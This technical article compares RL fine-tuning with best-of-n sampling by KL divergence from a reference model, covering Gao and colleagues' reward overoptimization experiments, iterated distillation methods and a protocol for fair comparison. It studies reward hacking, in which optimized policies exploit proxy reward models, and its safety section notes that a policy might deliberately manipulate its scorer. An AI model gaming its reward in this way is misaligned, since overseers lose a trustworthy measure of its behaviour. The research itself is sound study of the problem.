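The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are used inconsistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the divergence of the tuned model from the reference the forward KL, while Lambert calls the same quantity the reverse KL. It is safer to identify the direction from the formula or from which model wrote the answers. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses both directions, averaging over the base model's distribution on answers the base model wrote and over the trained policy's distribution on answers the policy wrote.

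The choice of reference model matters just as much. In RLHF it is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, but some reasoning models start RL directly from the raw base model. The distances moved in successive training stages don't add up to the total distance from the base model. In the earlier two-answer example, suppose supervised fine-tuning raises the better answer's probability from 10% to 50%, and RL then raises it to 100%. The first stage moves the model 0.51 nats and the second 0.69, but the final model is 2.30 nats from the base model.

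Using a raw base model as the reference can also make the distance large simply because fine-tuning teaches the answer format. If the base model would produce the required format only once in a thousand attempts, learning to always produce it accounts for 6.9 nats, even if the content has not improved. For a comparison with sampling, the reference should be the model that generates the samples.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

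The best-known early measurements come from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained dialogue models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and measured each one's divergence from its initial policy. The divergence was typically below 100 nats. Their penalty was only 0.001 points of reward per nat, so a divergence of 100 nats lowered the reward by 0.1 points. Their reward model predicts that people will prefer an answer with a 0.1-point lead 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for equally scored answers. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

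They also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. If a certain gain takes 25 nats, doubling it takes 100. Gao and colleagues later plotted their own RL curves against the same square root.

Bai and colleagues explained the pattern with a series expansion. For a small change to the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change, while the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the reward changes with the square root of the divergence. They concluded that most of RLHF training stays within this small-change range. But when rewards are normally distributed, the tilted distribution follows the same square-root relation at any divergence. A straight line on their plot is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stayed close to its start.

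They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given divergence. Mroueh's later bound for light-tailed rewards also grows with the square root of the divergence.

The relation concerns the proxy reward. To test how far that reward could be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against one while checking with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking.

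### Do fine-tuned models move tens of nats?

The published figures are hard to compare because they differ in unit, reference and stopping point. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured how far further fine-tuning moves a model already trained with RLHF.

| Source | Model and task | Reference | Divergence | Unit | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style model, summaries | Supervised fine-tune | 250, after deliberate overoptimization | Nats per answer | – |
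| Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3, answers from web search | Supervised fine-tune | About 12 | Nats per answer | – |
| Bai and colleagues | Up to 52 billion parameters, dialogue | Initial policy | Typically below 100 | Nats per answer | 0.001 |
| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2, positive film reviews | GPT-2 fine-tuned on reviews | 6.76 | Nats per answer | Implicit in DPO |
| *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* | Further fine-tuning after RLHF | Model before that fine-tuning | Mostly 0.3 or less | Nats per token | – |
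| *Closing the Loop* | Looped model, GSM8K | Reference policy in RL | 0.084 | Probably nats per token | – |
| *Closing the Loop* | Looped model, MATH | Reference policy in RL | 0.003 | Probably nats per token | – |

Long or weakly penalized RLHF runs between 2020 and 2022 moved models by roughly tens of nats, but the WebGPT model moved only about 12. The only recent figure for whole answers is below 10 nats, and it comes from using DPO on a small model with short texts.

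The other recent figures reach tens of nats only when converted from per-token to whole-answer values. For example, 0.3 nats per token comes to 60 nats over a 200-token answer. If the GSM8K figure of 0.084 is also per token, it comes to about 17 nats over 200 tokens, and sampling would need about 54 million answers to match it. If it is for the whole answer, drawing two answers and keeping the better one could move the model further. The figure's size and the usual practice in RL software suggest that it is per token.

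Length alone can make the total divergence large. At 0.003 nats per token, the rate of the MATH run that barely moved, a reasoning model writing 10,000 tokens would be 30 nats from its reference. For such models, tens of nats per answer should be common and hundreds possible, even if most tokens hardly change. These estimates are extrapolated from per-token figures, and whole-answer measurements of long reasoning are scarce.

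### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

One reason for the scarcity is that many developers no longer use a KL penalty. Early RLHF researchers tried to control the divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting the penalty coefficient $\beta$, but many recipes for reasoning models set $\beta$ to zero.

*DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but the paper argues that a model learning to reason at length may have to diverge significantly, so the restriction is "not necessary". The recipe also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty, protection against a reward model's errors.

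*DAPO* raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO. The published breakdown attributes the gain to other changes, such as skipping problems on which all sampled answers were right or all were wrong, so it doesn't show that removing the penalty helped. *DAPO* also gives no number for "diverge significantly". The recipe allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and at that length 0.001 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats. A model can therefore be far from its base in total and still have nearly the same next-token distribution at most positions, as *Sparse but Critical* found for DAPO.

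DAPO does limit each update. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% relative to the policy that generated the current batch, raising it further no longer improves the objective. But each batch comes from a newly updated policy, so the limit applies to each step and not to the total distance. A token could go from 1% to 90% in 19 such steps.

The trend has continued in 2026. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the penalty to zero. Developers of such agents now worry more about the gap between the model being trained and the slightly older copy that generates its data. Developers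 who don't keep a reference policy in memory can't routinely measure how far the model has moved from its starting point.

### How RL compares with supervised training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL, even without a KL penalty, moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does for the same accuracy on a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward. At the same accuracy, the RL models also lost less of their ability on unrelated benchmarks.

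To study the link between distance and forgetting, they built a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so many different policies are perfect. They measured forgetting on a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (an $R^2$ of 0.96), whether the network had learned by RL or from labels. In a language model with 3 billion parameters, the same kind of fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Lambert's lecture quotes only the toy figure, but the lower one is the better guide to language models.

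RL's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own answers. A simpler method that imitated only the model's own correct answers behaved like RL. Another method learned from both correct and wrong answers, but none came from the model itself, and it behaved like supervised training. In the toy task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

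Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, a proof that an idealized form of RL converges to the policy closest to the original among all policies that always pass a check. Real neural networks don't meet the conditions of the proof. The closest policy keeps the passing answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the original is the negative logarithm of the original pass rate, which is also the limit that best-of-n approaches with a pass-or-fail score. If a real run ends tens of nats away on problems that the original model could often solve, most of that movement was not needed to pass the check.

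"Closer" here means closer than after supervised training, which may still be farther than sampling can move the model. The forgetting curves also use the opposite KL direction, averaging over the original model's answers. This suits measuring forgetting because the divergence becomes large when the tuned model stops doing things the original did. In the toy task, though, the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The choice of direction matters far more for measuring distance. When every answer is rare, the divergence of best-of-n in the opposite direction is $(n-1)-\log n$, so best-of-64 moves 58.8 nats by this measure, compared with 3.17 by the usual one.

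## Comparing the two methods at equal reward

An RL run that ends 30 nats from its reference model has moved as far as best-of-n would with about $e^{31}$ (29 trillion) samples, but it may not have gained as much reward.

If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 29 trillion answers scores about 7.6 standard deviations above the average. If the RL model's answers score only 2.34 standard deviations above the average, the best of 64 answers from the reference model matches them, whatever the RL model's divergence. To compare the methods, we should therefore start from the RL model's reward and calculate how many reference answers are needed to match it.

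### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Most later comparisons build on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer it scored higher was labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and PPO without a KL penalty.

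One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. Their gold scores were −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge. Results for a single prompt are noisy, though, and among 30,000 answers the highest-ranked one, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

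Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed a simple curve for each method. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The $\alpha$ term describes the improvement, and the $\beta$ term describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ was nearly the same for all of them. The RL formula cannot hold close to the starting point because its slope would be infinite there.

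The formulas also determine where the gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain is gone at twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence. For RL, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ times that $d$, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For example, if best-of-n peaked at 2 nats, it would return to the reference model's gold reward at 8 nats, while an RL run that peaked at 20 nats would return to it at about 148 nats.

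In the measured curves, RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his post-training course, puts the difference at about a factor of ten. He also says that in the RL runs, the gold reward fell much more sharply against small reward models than against larger ones, where the decline also began later.

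Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They stopped best-of-n at 12,500 answers per prompt, a divergence of 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. Most of their 3,000-step PPO runs stayed below a divergence of 150, and they cut off the plots of those that went further. They caution that the two divergence scales are not the same, because they used the formula for best-of-n and a separate calculation for PPO.

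### Why the distances differ so much

Best-of-n always chooses among the reference policy's answers, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each RL step instead starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

If successive updates push in the same direction, log-probabilities shift in proportion to the number of steps. For small shifts, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the shift, so it grows with the square of the number of steps. A run with a KL divergence of 5 nats after 1,000 steps would then reach about 20 nats after 2,000 and 45 after 3,000. PPO's limit on the size of each update slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

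Divergence is still a useful measure within one method. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger policy's gold reward rose less but peaked at almost the same divergence.

### The same results by proxy reward

The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. RL at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. In this experiment, RL moved the model much further than best-of-n did and could also produce better answers.

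Some resemblance is to be expected. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. This fraction does not depend on the KL divergence, so two methods that select only on the proxy score would get the same gold reward at the same proxy reward. But gold reward never declines under this model, and the measured gold reward did. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that strong optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's errors on such answers no longer behave like noise.

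Collecting new labels during training should help with this second problem. Under the fitted RL formula, if its coefficients stay constant, dividing a run into $k$ stages with a new reward model for each adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. New labels do not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with penalties of different strengths. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not change the gold reward. Penalizing a run therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early.

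Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. In a discussion of the paper, they added that they had not always seen it with other settings, although they had seen it again in other environments. They guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that the extra steps somehow exploit the proxy.

Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With a single reward model, only a penalty of 0.2 prevented overoptimization, and it reduced performance considerably. With five reward models, combined so that disagreement between them lowered the reward, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, and performance barely fell. Improving the scorer therefore worked better than using a larger penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point.

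### Where the surplus nats go

An exact identity separates the divergence that a reward gain requires from the rest. Let $\pi$ be the RL policy, and let $\pi^{*}$ be the tilted distribution with the same average reward. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

This holds because the log-ratio of $\pi^{*}$ to the reference is $r/\beta-\log Z$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty per nat. This log-ratio depends on the answer only through the reward, so its average is the same under both policies, which have equal average reward. The first term on the right is the smallest divergence that can achieve this reward, and the second is the divergence beyond that minimum.

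If the reward is standard normal and an RL policy has moved 40 nats and gained 2.34 standard deviations, its surplus is about 37.3 nats, because the tilted distribution needs only 2.7 nats for that gain. Best-of-64 sampling produces the same gain with a surplus of about 0.4 nats.

A surplus of 37 nats can consist of changes that no reader would notice. Suppose that at 54 places in an answer the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and the RL policy always uses the first. Each place adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so together they account for the whole surplus. In a 1,000-token answer, that is about one token in nineteen. Best-of-n would keep the synonyms in their original proportions, because it selects only by score and these choices don't affect the score.

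Nakano and colleagues note that in real runs, RL also lowers the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over different answers. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 equally good answers to a prompt and the tuned model keeps only one, the tuned model moves 6.9 nats from the reference without increasing its reward.

Style is harder to classify. Lambert compares three pairs of open models before and after DPO. The earlier versions tend to answer in a single block of prose, and the later ones give the same facts under headers and in numbered lists. If lists raise the score, the move towards them is part of the change needed for the reward gain. If lists don't affect the score, the move is surplus, meaning only that the reward gain didn't require it. It may still be an improvement or a fault by some other standard.

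This is why Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes increase the divergence without raising either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. In the first version of their paper, they state that changes of the first kind exist, but in the conference version they say only that such changes "may exist". The synonyms show that they are possible, but the experiment did not measure how much of a real run's divergence they account for.

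### WebGPT's two comparisons

In WebGPT, people preferred best-of-64 to the reference 68% of the time and the RL model to the reference 58% of the time. In log-odds, the scale on which reward models predict preferences, best-of-64 gained 0.75 and RL gained 0.32. RL produced less than half the improvement at nearly four times the divergence.

However, the RL model did better than the reference when each reply used one draw instead of 64, so Nakano and colleagues describe RL as useful when inference compute is limited. They also calculated how best to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more draws, and chose 4 draws for their 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 64 for the 175-billion-parameter model.

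Combining the methods helped little. Keeping the best of many answers from the RL model was hardly better than doing the same with the reference model. One reason may be that the RL model's answers vary less, which leaves less to choose from. Another is that both methods exploit the same reward model, which RL may already have over-optimized.

### Recent comparisons

The clearest recent comparison, Wang and Ying's *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), compares the image generator SD3.5-M with versions trained by RL to follow prompts such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". For each prompt in a harder benchmark, GenEval2, they generated 128 images and picked the one with the highest automatic score, which was also the score they reported. The table gives the average of these scores for the base model and two RL-trained versions, named after their training methods.

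| Images drawn | Base model | FlowGRPO | GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.364 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.488 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.545 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.644 |

On harder prompts, fewer than four draws from the base model matched the reward of one draw from either RL model, even though RL had raised the score from 0.63 to 0.95 on the easier benchmark used for training. When each model drew the same number of images, the RL models were ahead at first, but the base model had overtaken GRPO-Guard by the 16th image and FlowGRPO by the 32nd.

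The reversal occurs because the best of n draws tends to come from a higher rank as n grows. Wang and Ying prove that RL's advantage at n draws is the average difference between the two models' rewards at each rank $u$, weighted by $nu^{n-1}$. With one draw, every rank counts equally, but with many draws nearly all the weight falls on the top ranks, where RL had made the results worse. RL kept its lead on two other tasks. The lead shrank with more draws when the models had to render text inside images, and it stayed about constant in a test of general human preference.

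Sampling does much worse where the base model can hardly do the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models (2025)* describes using RL to train the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to draw by writing vector-graphics code. Its score on a test of combining objects, colours and positions rose from 8.8 to 60.8. The paper also compares best-of-n from a checkpoint after 30 training steps with best-of-n from later checkpoints. Extending a straight-line fit far beyond the data suggests that the early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to catch up, or roughly 13 to 17 nats. Because of that extrapolation, only the general size of these numbers is meaningful.

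Several studies of text find RL ahead of sampling but give the sampler no reward to select with. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on factual questions from 21% to 34%, while a majority vote over 32 answers from the original model improved accuracy only a little. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that the model gives only occasionally, but a good scorer could. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested power sampling, which favours answers that already have high probability under the model. On school and university mathematics, it sometimes rivalled RL for models with 3 billion parameters. On competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary sampling, and RL did better than both. These results are stronger evidence for the value of a task reward than for the value of changing the weights.

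### Does the extra distance matter for safety?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Some find the similar proxy-gold curves reassuring. They argue that at equal proxy reward, RL exploits the reward model about as much as sampling does, so its extra KL divergence does no additional harm.

The objection is that two policies can have the same proxy and gold scores and still differ in ways that neither score measures. A sampler returns answers that the reference policy would occasionally give, whereas an RL policy with a surplus of 37 nats may routinely give answers that the reference would almost never give.

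A KL penalty brings RL closer to best-of-n because it increases the proxy reward per nat. But in the published curves, even penalized runs were further from the reference than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, and the penalty did not improve the gold reward per nat.

The experiment cannot settle the question because its gold reward is only a model of people's preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for policies that can.

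The size of the surplus is also a poor guide to harm. The synonyms add 37 nats and are harmless. If a policy gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and the reference gave it once in a million, the risk has risen ten-thousandfold, but the change can add as little as 0.08 nats. A large surplus does mean that much of the model's change was not needed to earn its reward. Though not evidence of harm, that is a good reason to test the model on things the scorer ignores.

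### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Start both methods from the same reference policy, and tune its sampling settings first. For Nakano and colleagues, careful tuning of the reference closed much of the gap they had originally seen between it and RL. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the untrained Qwen3-4B matched an RL-trained version in the number of problems solved at least once, but only after its attempts covered a range of temperatures.

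2. Optimize against the same scorer, and judge the results with a measure that neither method has optimized. Repeat this with a second scorer if possible, because the choice can favour one side. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can be worse for RLHF than a less accurate one. Unlike best-of-n, RL also depends on the differences between scores.

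3. Test on prompts that played no part in training the policy or the scorer, and include some that are harder than the training prompts.

4. Save checkpoints throughout the RL run and repeat the run with several penalties, as Brown and colleagues did to plot reward against divergence. At each checkpoint, record the proxy reward, the gold reward and the divergence for whole answers.

5. Draw a large pool of answers from the reference policy for each prompt, and calculate the average best-of-n reward for every n up to the size of the pool. For each checkpoint, find the n that gives the same proxy reward, and separately the n that gives the same gold reward. If even the whole pool falls short, report its size as a lower bound. Don't fill the gap by converting the checkpoint's nats into samples.

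6. Estimate the surplus from the same pool. Weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and adjust $\beta$ until the weighted average reward equals the checkpoint's. The required divergence is then the average reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$, as follows from the derivation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Subtract it from the measured divergence. A pool of 1,000 answers cannot represent a tilted distribution more than 6.9 nats away, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before that.

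7. Count all the computation. For sampling, this means generating and scoring n answers per reply. For RL, it means one answer per reply plus a share of the training cost, which shrinks as the model serves more replies. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the cost of evaluating rewards in its budgets, and with a large reward model that cost can be substantial. Finally, run best-of-n on the RL model as well, since a model that wins with one draw may lose with 32.

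## How repeated training goes beyond what sampling can afford

Best-of-n starts from the same reference policy for every reply, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the divergence from that policy. Training can store the result of one round of selection in the weights and start the next round from there. The simplest case to analyse is repeated distillation, where each round trains the model to produce in one draw what a sampling procedure that uses more compute would return.

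### Ten rounds of best-of-8

Suppose we run best-of-n on the reference policy and train a model to reproduce the distribution of winners exactly. We then run best-of-n on the new model, train again, and continue for $k$ rounds with the same scorer. Assume for now that no two answers tie.

Let $t$ be a rank under the original reference policy. The first round's winner ranks below $t$ only if all n draws do, which has probability $t^n$. The distilled model produces such winners in single draws, so n draws from it all rank below $t$ with probability $(t^n)^n=t^{n^2}$. After $k$ rounds the probability is $t^{n^k}$, exactly as if we had drawn $n^k$ answers from the reference policy and kept the best. The divergence is therefore

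$$\mathrm{KL}=k\log n-1+n^{-k}$$

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Answers drawn per training prompt | Equivalent single best-of-n | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 32 | 4,096 | 7.32 |
| 7 | 56 | 2.1 million | 13.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.07 billion | 19.8 |

Each round after the first adds about log 8, or 2.08 nats, for eight more draws, so the number of draws grows linearly with the divergence instead of exponentially. Smaller rounds produce more divergence from the same number of draws. Forty rounds of best-of-2 take 80 draws, as do ten rounds of best-of-8, but they reach 26.7 nats, which would take about 1.1 trillion samples in a single round. However, they require four times as many rounds of training.

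The computation used for training is spread over all later replies. With 100,000 training prompts, ten rounds of best-of-8 require 8 million answers. If the model then produces 100 million replies, that adds 0.08 answers per reply, plus a share of the computation for the training itself. Sampling alone would require 1.07 billion answers for every reply. Even a single round of training can reduce the total number of answers generated. It requires 800,000 answers and saves seven per reply, so the savings match the answers generated for training after about 114,000 replies.

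RL also builds on its own earlier updates, which is why divergence grew so fast in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs. However, RL follows no such exact formula.

### How training reaches answers it has never drawn

Eighty samples from the reference policy will almost never include an answer that it gives once in a billion attempts. Training can still make such an answer common by improving its parts separately.

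Suppose an answer has 30 steps, the reference policy gets each one right half the time, and the score is the number of correct steps. A fully correct answer comes up once in $2^{30}$ draws, which is again 1.07 billion. An average answer has 15 correct steps, and the best of eight has about 18.9. If the model trains on many of these best-of-eight answers until it gets each step right 63% of the time, its average answer will have 18.9 correct steps, and its best of eight will have about 22.6. After five rounds of sampling and training, or 40 draws per prompt, the model gets about 99% of steps right and most of its answers are fully correct.

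This model outperforms exact distillation. Five exact rounds would equal best-of-32,768, which averages about 26 correct steps. Because the model learns each step's success rate separately, it can combine good steps from different winners. It also moves further from its starting point, about 19 nats compared with at most 9.4. Training can therefore exceed the limits given by the formula for exact distillation.

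The example depends on the scorer giving partial credit. If it accepts only fully correct answers, the chance that 800,000 first-round draws include even one success is less than one in a thousand. Without a success, the model would have nothing to learn from, and every later round would start from the same policy. If one answer in 10,000 were correct, the same draws would include about 80 successes. That might be enough to learn from, if what the model learns on those prompts carries over to the others.

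### Three ways to distil best-of-n

The obvious method, fine-tuning the model on the best answers, makes poor use of the data. When Gui and colleagues tried it, the fine-tuned model was only marginally better than the reference model. Their own method, BoNBoN, draws eight answers per prompt from the reference policy, keeps the best and the worst, and trains the model on a weighted sum of two losses.

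The first loss raises the winner's probability. The second compares how much the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities have changed from the reference, and pushes the difference towards the value it has under best-of-n:

$$(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8 this is 18.15 nats, although best-of-8 is only 1.20 nats from the reference. The difference is large because best-of-8 hardly ever returns an answer that would come last among eight. When the second loss is used alone, the model can satisfy it by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the losing answer's falls more. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

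On a dialogue task, BoNBoN trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to a win rate of about 85% against its reference model, while best-of-8 sampling would win 88.9%. Models trained with DPO or a closely related method had to diverge further from the reference to reach comparable win rates, and some nearly doubled the average answer length.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, instead train on the model's own answers. Their objective is to minimize the divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution. A simpler lower bound on this objective, which performed about as well, is

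$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log F(y)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of reference answers that score lower than $y$. This is the usual penalized objective with log-rank as the reward and a penalty of $1/(n-1)$ per nat, so PPO can optimize it. Aiming for best-of-512 instead of best-of-8 means changing one coefficient, and it takes no extra draws. Amini and colleagues estimate $F$ once, before training, from about 200 reference answers per prompt.

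They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, with n up to 512, which corresponds to a divergence of 5.2 nats. They then pooled the runs from four fine-tuning methods and looked for the runs with the best trade-offs against divergence.

| Method | Share of the best runs by win rate | Share of the best runs by average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
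| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Actual best-of-n sampling did better than all four, so distillation lost some of the benefit of sampling. BoNBoN did much worse here than in its own paper, which suggests that its advantage depends on the task or the implementation.

A large n also magnifies errors in the estimated ranks. Best-of-n weights an answer by its rank to the power $n-1$. At n = 8, an answer at rank 0.995 gets 4% more weight than one at rank 0.99, but at n = 512 it gets 13 times as much. When ranks are estimated from 200 reference answers, those two ranks differ by only one reference answer.

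### BOND and its moving anchor

This is one reason Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, prefer several rounds with a small n. Their method, best-of-n distillation, minimizes a weighted sum of the divergences in both directions between the model and the best-of-n distribution. Minimizing one divergence means training on the winners, which covers everything that best-of-n might return but can spread the model's probability too widely. Minimizing the other means training on the model's own answers with log-rank as the reward, which concentrates probability on high-ranking answers but can destroy variety. On a news summarization task, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences.

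In the iterated form, the n answers come from an anchor, a copy of the model that starts as the reference policy and is updated every 1,000 training steps. When Sessa and colleagues trained toward a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target, the reward soon levelled off, while iterated runs with n = 2 or n = 4 kept improving. Both kinds of run had essentially the same reward at a given divergence, so iteration moved the model further from the reference policy without increasing the reward per nat.

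The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt at each step, two from the anchor and one from the current model. The better anchor answer serves as a training example. The model's own answer gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers. An answer of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches the log-rank reward of an answer at rank 0.5. The anchor's weights are a moving average, updated at every step with 2% of the current model's weights.

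Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm, on Google's Gemma 7B. J-BOND's divergence from the reference grew linearly, as expected if each round adds a constant amount. At a given divergence, J-BOND achieved higher reward than REINFORCE did with any of four KL penalties. The best J-BOND checkpoint scored 54.2% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and the best REINFORCE checkpoint scored 45.4%, but on the harder MATH set they scored 28% and 26.8%. Another language model compared each method's answers with those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's average score was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE's.

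### When the assumptions fail

Ties in the scores affect the equivalence least. The scores after $k$ rounds still have the same distribution as those from best-of-$n^k$, and a theorem by Beirami and colleagues shows that the divergence formula becomes an upper bound.

The losses from imperfect distillation compound over repeated rounds. If each round of best-of-8 achieves only what an exact best-of-4 would, ten rounds match best-of-n with about a million samples instead of a billion, and the divergence is 12.9 nats instead of 19.8.

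A student that only partly copies its teacher can score nearly as well while staying much closer to the base model. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), a student based on Qwen3-4B imitated a stronger teacher for only ten training steps. It averaged 71.1 on mathematics competitions, compared with the teacher's 73.8, and diverged a quarter as much from the base model. In a control experiment, training the teacher further without distillation did not steadily improve it, and the paper suggests that errors may have accumulated.

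Repeated selection also uses up the variety it depends on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse repeated retraining on samples chosen by soft best-of-n with $\beta=1$. With many candidates per choice, $t$ rounds give the tilted distribution with $\beta=1/t$. They prove that each round raises the average exponentiated reward by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the guaranteed gain shrinks to zero as the answers become equally good. The process converges to the highest-scoring answers the starting model could give, in their original relative proportions.

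A distilled model has to generalize from its training prompts to new ones, while a sampler applies the scorer to every prompt it receives. Amini and colleagues trained on Reddit posts about relationships and tested on posts from other Reddit forums. They mostly found no significant difference in performance, but the task and the site were the same. In Wang and Ying's study of image models, RL improved performance much less on harder prompts than on the training benchmark. A divergence measured on training prompts may therefore overstate how far a model has moved on other prompts.

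The reward model will also have to score answers unlike any in its training data. A training set of 65,000 comparisons contains at most 130,000 answers. If they came from the reference policy, about four would rank in the top 1/32,768, the region from which five rounds of best-of-8 typically select. Ten rounds typically select from the top one-billionth, and the chance that the data contain even one answer from that region is about one in 8,000.

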